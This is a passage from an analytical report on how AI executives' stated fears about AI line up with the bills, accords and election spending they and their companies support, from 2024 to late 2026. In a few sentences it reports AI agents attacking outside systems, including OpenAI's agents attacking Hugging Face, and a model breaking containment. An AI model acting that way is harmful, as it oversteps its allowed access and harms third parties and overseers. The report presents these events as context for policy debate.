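David Sacks criticised Amodei's call and added that AI laboratories set the technological frontier themselves, which suggests he thought they could slow down without a law. His remarks appear in Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a reprint of a *New York Times* guide to the debate. The guide also lists the venture investor Marc Andreessen among those who want to speed up, but it relies on his earlier statements and does not quote him on the essay.

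### Beliefs and policies compared

The table below covers eleven people. Where possible, we took the stated danger from an earlier or separate remark, because a belief inferred from the policy would automatically agree with it. Most of these remarks come from Lovely's collection and from Business Standard. The rung shows where the person appeared to stand in September 2026, and "4 or higher" means support for new binding rules of an unclear type. A dash means Business Standard's guide gives no specific benefit.

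| Executive | Stated danger | Stated benefit | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | One in four that AI's future goes "really, really badly" (2025) | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | 6 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Potentially catastrophic" risks, in a company post he shared (2025) | "Widely distributed abundance" | 4 or higher |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10 to 20% that AI goes bad | – | 3 or higher |
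| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Stakes comparable to those of climate change | – | 4 or higher |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Superintelligence is the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb | – | None named; favours deterrence |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Runaway AI would be "a real problem", but the arrival of human-level AI is no worry (2023) | Abundance for 8 billion people | 3 |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Humanity may at some point lose control of the technology (2023) | Large enough that missing it is the greater danger | 4 or higher |
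| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Fewer car accidents and better medical care | 2 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Has never worried about AI (2023); 0% chance that the world ends in 2030 | People can know everything and do anything | 2 |
| David Sacks, government adviser | The forecasts of doom were wrong (2025) | – | Between 1 and 3 |
| Marc Andreessen, venture investor | "Existential risk" is an enemy of progress (2023) | Faster technological progress | 1 |

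Both of Altman's entries come from Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development*, which covers a post by OpenAI. A company post is weaker evidence of his own belief than something he said himself, and he has sounded less worried at other times.

The numbers in the table measure different things. Huang's 0% was for the world ending in 2030, so it doesn't cover later years or lesser disasters. His 2023 remark that he had never worried about the technology is better evidence that his concern is low.

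Musk's and Amodei's figures are chances of a bad outcome, which need not mean extinction. In 2023, Amodei's estimate included misuse by people or states, conflict that AI might provoke, and a society unable to cope with the technology. He also thinks the probability depends on what companies and governments do. Hindustan Times reports that he agreed more than he disagreed with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but said the chance of something going wrong was very low if people took the right path. We therefore can't conclude that Amodei is more worried than Musk just because his figure is 25% and Musk's is 10 to 20%.

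### How many fit the rule

Under a simple version of the rule, the more concerned executives would support new binding rules (the fourth rung or higher) and the less concerned ones would not. Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Wang have all described AI as a grave danger. The other six have dismissed the danger or mentioned it without much alarm.

For seven of the eleven executives, the level of concern about AI clearly matches the regulation they want. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis are concerned and want binding rules, while Zuckerberg, Huang, Sacks and Andreessen are unconcerned and prefer few or none. Whether Musk and Nadella fit this pattern depends on which of their statements we count, so the total could be as high as nine. Wang and Pichai don't fit.

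This is better than chance, but possibly not by much. If five of the eleven people are concerned, five support binding rules, and concern is unrelated to support, between five and six people will fit on average. At least seven would fit about 39% of the time, and at least nine about 7% of the time. So the case for the rule depends heavily on how we classify two ambiguous people.

Optimism predicts less well which rules an executive wants. Amodei and Huang both expect enormous benefits from AI, but Amodei wants the strictest rules in the table and Huang wants no new ones.

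A random sample of technology executives might show a weaker pattern. The *New York Times* was mapping a conflict, so its guide probably favours people with clear, opposing views. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2023 that anything able to kill a million people should be regulated, and Bill Gates has recently warned of job losses and attacks and called for an international organisation to manage AI. Both would fit the rule. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would not clearly fit. He said that controlling a superintelligence would be harder than any challenge humanity has faced, but he proposed that companies remove speculation about machine consciousness from their training documents.

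The September statements are also not independent. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella all responded to the same essay within days, while Coxon's warning was drawing more than 100 million views. Joining a popular call was easier than proposing a rule alone would have been. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful in public, because it had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing. The beliefs in the table date from as far back as 2016, and some may have changed.

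### The executives who fit badly

Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and argued for regulating it before it's too late. In 2023, he backed a call to halt AI development for six months. But he spent heavily to elect President Trump and briefly joined the administration to lead its cost-cutting and deregulation effort. By mid-September, Trump had rejected the executives' calls to limit AI. Musk's political spending suggests that AI regulation was not his first priority, but it doesn't prove that his fear is insincere, because he may have supported Trump for reasons unrelated to AI.

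In September, Musk suggested that leading companies let competitors test their models before release. Competitors would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Mint describes the idea as a market-based mechanism rather than a law. If this is what Musk wants now, he is on the third rung, despite years of asking for something stricter.

Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is harder to place on the ladder because it measures only rules on companies. He co-wrote a strategy paper that compares superintelligence to the nuclear bomb, and he prefers deterrence as the remedy. Deterrence works through threats between states, so it gives the government a large role without necessarily imposing any duty on AI companies. Severe concern can therefore lead to a demand for strong government action that isn't regulation.

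Pichai is a less clear exception than he first seems. He is less alarmed than Amodei but has said for years that AI is "too important not to regulate well". He prefers rules for particular uses of AI, which might cover a medical tool or a hiring system but not the training of powerful models. He and Amodei could therefore both support binding rules but agree on almost none of them.

Pichai's level of concern is also uncertain. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him about the downsides of AI in 2023, he said humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. The programme's voice-over then applied the remark to disinformation and fake images. If he meant loss of control in general, he may belong with the concerned executives, in which case he would fit the rule.

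Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. By September 2026 he was saying that superintelligence isn't worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. He could have become more worried, but the two statements are compatible because someone can welcome powerful AI and still insist on controlling it. If he supports only voluntary pacing by companies, he fits the rule after all.

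### Changes up to December 2026

The clearest movement was among people who already wanted rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess risks before releasing a frontier model, and also when they start to train it or to use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
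- A government body, or a third party that it authorises, would test and audit models. Authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. Authorities could extend the wait.
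- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and authorities could stop the training or deployment of models that fell short.

The compulsory wait moves Amodei from the sixth rung to a mild version of the seventh, because a law would then directly slow development. Anthropic also voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving the next one. Both steps involve some sacrifice for the company, but it can reverse them at any time.

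Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. His optimism therefore limits how strict a rule he will accept. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all relevant parties took part. His answer would show whether he opposes a pause mainly because he fears that others would not join it.

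His position on preemption is harder to follow. He wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. But a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked earlier in the autumn would have overridden a significant amount of state law, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Either the company's view changed within weeks, or the company was more willing to compromise in its draft than its chief executive was in his essay.

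On 30 November, Altman also published a proposal with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model is doing. In a post reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him and that the details would matter a lot.

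If a government enforced these limits, Altman would be on the seventh rung. But he and Brockman described them as standards for AI developers to share and did not say a law should impose them. Altman had become more specific about his concern over control but was still vague about the kind of regulation he wanted.

There is no sign of a similar shift among the opponents. Huang and Zuckerberg signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of September, but Amodei, Altman, Musk and Pichai also signed, so signing it doesn't distinguish the two from the others. CityNews reports that in early December, after a Senate committee had questioned Huang, Senator Elizabeth Warren still expected him to oppose meaningful federal regulation of his business.

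## What executives and their companies did when laws were proposed

Several American bills between 2024 and 2026 forced companies to take positions on specific rules, which is harder than saying that governments should regulate AI. Some companies and executives also spent large sums on elections. Companies whose leaders were more worried about AI were mostly more favorable to binding rules, with OpenAI the main exception. Anthropic has supported regulation most consistently, but in October 2026 it was circulating a draft law that many advocates of AI safety considered too weak.

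### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, the bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Their developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down.

By August, the amended bill also required each developer to adopt a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each company could decide the details of its plan. Developers had to be honest with the public about these plans and pay for outside audits, though they could ignore the auditors' recommendations. If someone used a model to cause foreseeable harm, a court would consider the quality of the developer's plan when deciding whether it was liable. The audits put the bill on the fifth rung of the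 ladder of regulatory preference.

Leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of grave danger, but the companies disagreed about the bill in letters they sent on 21 August 2024. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that Amodei signed, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had offered support only if legislators amended the bill, and it judged the new version to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal.

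Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state government to issue detailed guidance, which Anthropic thought too rigid for such a young science. The amended bill dropped the division but still let the attorney general ask a court to enforce any part of the law before a disaster, a power Anthropic called "a vector for overreach".

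The letter shows why a worried executive might support a safety bill only cautiously. Amodei thought some rules were urgent because he expected that AI could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years. But he also thought nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so detailed rules might require the wrong ones. He preferred flexible requirements at first and thought stricter ones could make sense in two or three years. His later calls for the government to have the power to block models are consistent with that timetable.

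OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in its letter to Wiener but said it supported federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of California, and that the federal government should set rules on national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports.

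Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be better in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not acted. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal law, but until Congress acts, that preference has the same practical effect as preferring no law.

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint, and Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Musk supported it, although his company, xAI, would probably have had to comply. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

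### The moratorium and SB 53

In 2025, a clause in a budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without putting federal safety rules in place of state ones. Someone who wanted strong federal rules would have had little reason to support the clause, so support for it is better evidence of opposition to regulation than OpenAI's letter on SB 1047. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

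ynet (2026), summarising an investigation by Politico, reports that technology giants had used their influence in the Trump administration to promote the clause. It does not give each company's position. Amodei has called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Meta's later spending suggests that it disliked state rules, since it set up a political group partly to counter them.

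After the Senate vote, the administration tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous".

Wiener tried again in California with SB 53, which became law. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill would require large developers to publish their security policies, disclose risk analyses and report security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers, or risk fines. Anthropic supported the bill because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

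Anthropic was more enthusiastic about SB 53 than about the stricter SB 1047. Its support for SB 53 is only weak evidence of how much regulation its leaders would accept, because the bill mostly required things the company already did. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic noted that it, Google and OpenAI all had safety frameworks similar to those SB 1047 would have required. Still, a company that wanted no binding rules would not have needed to endorse a transparency law.

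### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote June's draft Great American AI Act, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to single out the largest models. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In return, the federal government would get the power to halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

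The bill would therefore give the federal government a strict power while taking powers away from the states, so a company could like one part and dislike the other. Companies' positions on the bill are less well documented than their positions on SB 1047. Trahan's office listed nine organisations that had praised the federal bill, but the list did not include CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for a single national standard.

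On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks on AI. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, arguing that the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Altman and Amodei had publicly agreed on pacing that weekend, but their companies disagreed about which negotiations in Congress to support.

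In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its main terms:

- Frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models and report serious incidents.
- Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the laboratories. A laboratory could pay its evaluator directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
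- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department could not block a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.
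- The law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Critics objected that the draft was weaker than a compromise already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier laboratories had. But he noted that the draft gave the government almost no power to write further rules and a much weaker emergency shutdown power than the FRONTIER Act did. He thought the draft's auditing provisions were better in some ways, because auditors would work continuously and have better access to information.

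Others were harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected especially to the timing, because he feared that a Republican Congress about to end would override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that Wiener also thought the draft did not protect the public adequately. David Sacks, by contrast, criticized the draft's lower threshold for counting a system as frontier AI, saying that it could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

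Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that, "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two are compatible if the draft counts as a strong federal law, but most critics thought it didn't.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on 18 October, and thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him. Cimino said that the draft bill did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. He promised to revise the text on preemption so that states would keep an important role, including in setting standards for evaluators. He said Anthropic would also reconsider the damage thresholds and look for ways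 to stop laboratories from choosing lenient evaluators.

Cimino defended the thresholds by saying that they came from California's SB 53. This is a weak defence, because SB 53 is a transparency law. A high threshold there limits what a company must plan for and disclose, whereas in Anthropic's draft it would limit when the government could stop a model, which matters far more. thezvi objected that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything under such thresholds. That seems right about the power to block a model, but Cimino said the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

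Anthropic proposed only a narrow power to block models, even though its chief executive is very worried about AI. According to thezvi, the company feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Bullock's more sympathetic suggestion was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad power. Anthropic had recently faced this kind of risk. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

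Fear of abuse could explain the role for a judge and perhaps the high thresholds. It explains less well why the draft lets laboratories pay their own evaluators or overrides state audit rules, because neither provision would do much to restrain a hostile president. So commercial interests or a desire to win Republican votes probably also shaped the draft.

The draft was still stricter in one respect than what Anthropic had wanted two years earlier. In 2024, Anthropic worried about letting California's attorney general seek a court order before any harm occurred. In 2026, it proposed giving the Commerce Department a narrow version of that power, and also letting a court stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model internally. Amodei's November essay went further on both blocking models and state powers, possibly in response to the backlash.

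### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, before the leak, leaders from both sides of the debate signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on behalf of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. CityNews names Altman as the signatory for OpenAI, but Reuters names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The difference matters a little because Altman's signature would be some evidence of his own view, whereas Brockman would have signed only for the company.

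The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety and to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord imposes no legal duty, so it belongs on the third rung of the ladder.

People who disagreed about legislation could sign the accord for different reasons. Amodei could see its outside auditors as a step towards the embedded evaluators he had proposed two weeks earlier, and signing didn't rule out later regulation. Zuckerberg could accept outside scrutiny that the law didn't require. After several incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside systems, no executive could easily refuse to promise that their own tools wouldn't do the same.

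### Money in the 2026 elections

Election donations are better evidence of executives' views than signatures on the accord, because donors gave large sums and the money went to groups with opposing aims. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favours one federal framework over state laws and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to election filings that Reuters reviewed. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the group's main super PAC had received $75.8 million by the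 end of June. Some of the $75 million from these donors may have come later, but they clearly provided most of the money.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up the rival Public First network to support candidates who want to regulate AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzed election records, found that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since a donation for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Public First Action's total funding at $80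 million, half of it from Anthropic.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework in place of state laws | Stricter safeguards, with a role for states |
| Known large donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for candidate elections |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
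| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Other counts are lower. CNBC's figures up to 20 October, which UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* repeats, are about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards. Politico's, as ynet reports them, are $27.9 million and $44.4 million. The counts probably cover different committees and dates, but supporters of stricter rules spent more in all three. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

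The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee in the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June, 39% to 35%. Afterwards, the AI groups spent much less on close races. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

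#### Whether OpenAI itself gave money

The Brockmans, not OpenAI, are on record as donors to Leading the Future. Gizmodo (2026) found that each gave it $12.5 million in 2025 and the same amount to a super PAC supporting President Trump. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had not donated to any super PAC and that Brockman's support was personal. Some accounts, however, treat OpenAI as a backer of Leading the Future. ynet describes it as one of the two founders, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists it among the companies and people who together gave over $180 million to AI-related political groups.

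OpenAI is not entirely separate from Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave money. The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, so Leamer's claim can't be checked against election filings. The best-supported conclusion is that Brockman gave money, OpenAI did not fund the super PAC, and at least one senior OpenAI executive helped set it up.

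Brockman's $25 million donation is hard to reconcile with his public statements. The money went to a group that attacked the author of a state safety law, but he wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and in November 2026 he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. He may object only to state laws, or he may have become more worried after making the donation.

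Brockman later cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI, where many employees had objected to it, so the cancellation is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about regulation. Seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose Leading the Future. Their donations were tiny compared with Brockman's, but they show that it can be misleading to attribute one set of political views to a whole company.

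#### Meta and Musk

Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, which aims partly to counter state AI rules, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. This fits Zuckerberg's low concern and his preference for leaving safety to companies. A reporter quoted by thezvi says Meta put $65 million into politics but then took back $25 million. Meta may have withdrawn the money simply because it thought the spending was no longer helping.

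Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the Leading the Future and Public First networks combined. NDTV Profit does not link this spending to AI regulation, which again suggests that regulation was not his first priority.

### Congress after the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

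The result has already affected the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

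The majorities are too small for Democrats to pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. This favours the companies that want no new law, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

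But the opponents can't rely on everyone they funded to oppose regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the group also backed Obernolte in his June primary. The following month, he co-sponsored a bill that would let the government halt dangerous models, although the bill's original preemption clause was close to what the group wanted.

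### Comparing leaders' concern with their companies' conduct

The table below lists each leader's stated concern and their company's position on the main bills. A dash means that the letters and reports named above contain no clear position.

| Company | Leader's stated concern | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High (Amodei) | Cautiously in favour | In favour | Proposed its own bill, with less enforcement than the FRONTIER Act |
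| OpenAI | High (Altman) | Against | – | Most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks |
| xAI | High (Musk) | In favour (Musk himself) | – | – |
| Google | High (Hassabis), less clear (Pichai) | Expressed concerns | – | – |
| Meta | Low (Zuckerberg) | Expressed concerns | – | Funded a group that opposes state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Low (Andreessen) | Against | – | Funded a group that wants one federal framework |

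SB 1047 allows the best comparison because all six took a side or at least expressed a view. If we leave out Google, where the leaders' concern is unclear, and count Meta as opposed, four of the remaining five fit the pattern that worried leaders support binding rules. OpenAI is the exception. But with only five cases, both supporters of the bill would come from the three worried leaders 30% of the time even if concern had no effect.

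OpenAI's opposition also dates from 2024, and Altman has since asked for US regulation, so his company might support a similar bill today. But it might prefer a weaker one, since OpenAI was the most enthusiastic supporter of Senate talks that safety groups considered too friendly to the industry.

How much a company's actions reveal about an executive's own view depends on who took them. Amodei signed Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 himself, so it is good evidence of what he was willing to defend. Kwon made OpenAI's case against the bill in a letter. Altman could presumably have stopped him, so the letter shows that Altman accepted the position but not how strongly he held it. Google's letter is even weaker evidence of Hassabis's view, because he ran only one part of the company and may have had no say in it.

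Personal donations don't have this problem, but Brockman's show that a donor's motive can be unclear. A donor to Leading the Future might want few rules of any kind, or might want strict federal rules and dislike only state laws. Support for the revised FRONTIER Act would help to separate these motives, because the bill would leave stricter state laws in place and a company could no longer support it mainly to escape them.

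## How equal fear of AI can lead to different policies

Amodei, Altman and Musk have all warned of grave danger from AI, but they have asked governments for different things. One likely reason is that an executive's support for a rule depends on how much of the danger they think it would remove and what drawbacks they expect, as well as on how much they fear AI.

### A simple model of when a rule is worth having

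Suppose someone judges a proposed rule by four numbers:

- p is the chance of a catastrophe without the rule.
- r is the share of that chance that the rule would remove.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- c is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that it delays or prevents.

The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by p × r, so it is worth having if p × r × L is greater than c. The table below applies this test to three imaginary people, using invented numbers and a rule that costs 0.3% of L.

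| Person | p | r | p × r | Position when c is 0.3% of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2% | Supports the rule |
| B | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Opposes the rule |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | Supports the rule |

A and B fear AI equally, and ten times as much as C does. Only B opposes the rule, because B thinks it would hardly work.

In this model, fear still affects which rules a person supports. Someone as fearful as B would support any rule that removed more than 3% of the danger, while someone as fearful as C would support only rules that removed more than 30%. So in a large group, the more fearful people should support more rules, unless they also tend to expect rules to remove less of the danger.

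The share r includes only what the rule adds to existing laws and commercial pressures. An executive who believes that lawsuits already make companies careful might put r close to zero, however large the danger. r can be negative if the rule makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by holding back careful companies and letting reckless ones overtake them. A more fearful person would then have more reason to oppose the rule. Amodei's objection to a complete pause is partly of this kind, since he worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

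Optimism affects the result by raising c, the harm from delay. If A expected AI to cure many diseases soon, A might put c at 3% of L instead of 0.3%. A would then oppose the rule even though A was no less afraid.

A person's preferred policy can also change while their fear stays the same. Amodei came to think that a delay would achieve more, although his stated estimate of the risk barely changed.

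The model's main weakness is that it assumes people weigh the costs and benefits to everyone. An AI company would pay much of the cost of a strict rule, while most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on other people. An executive who considered only the company's share could therefore oppose a rule that easily passes the test. It is also very hard to estimate r for a rule nobody has tried, so two well-informed people's honest estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more.

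### Two views of where the danger comes from

How much an executive expects from a rule depends largely on how they think AI would cause harm.

On one view, AI is a tool, and the harm comes from people who misuse it or companies that build it carelessly. Governments can then treat AI much like other dangerous products, with safety standards, criminal penalties for misuse and liability for makers. David Sacks talks about AI in roughly this way. In an interview covered in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". He also thinks companies already have good reason to be careful, and told Amodei and Altman, "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. Huang and Zuckerberg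 similarly rely on existing law and companies' good sense.

On the other view, the danger comes from the capability itself. A system that is much more capable than the people overseeing it might pursue goals that nobody intended, and even a careful maker might not know how to prevent this. Liability would also help little, since no court could compensate people for extinction. People who hold this view have proposed at least three conflicting responses.

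The strictest policy is to ban such systems. None of the eleven executives compared earlier has asked for a ban. As an example of this position, Sacks named a politician, Senator Bernie Sanders, whose policy he summed up as "shut it all down".

Another response is to slow down until people can control AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alexandr Wang wrote in September that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He seems to have meant that Meta might have to make progress on alignment before building much more powerful models. But he was describing his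 own company's work and did not ask for a law.

The remaining response is to build powerful AI before someone less careful does. Anthropic gives this reason for its existence. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. Executives who choose this response may still disagree about regulation. A company that wants to stay ahead might resist a rule that slows it down, but support one that slows its competitors at least as much.

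An executive can fear both the misuse of AI and the capability itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal in June included compulsory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. The first two are mainly forms of misuse, while loss of control comes from the capability itself. Automated research and development could make the other three risks arrive sooner.

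Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines the two views within a single threshold. It recommends that, once AI can greatly speed up research, developers make a strong case that three sources are unlikely to cause a catastrophe: outside users, including teams backed by powerful states; the company's own staff, including the chief executive; and the models themselves.

It can be hard to tell which view motivates a proposal. Altman's wish to give society time to adapt would make sense whether he feared losing control of AI or only wanted people to fix vulnerable software before criminals had better tools.

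### Evidence from experts and podcast guests

Two studies suggest that people who discuss AI risk do divide roughly along these lines, although neither was designed to study executives or regulation.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sent a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academic researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field looked at which answers tended to go together.

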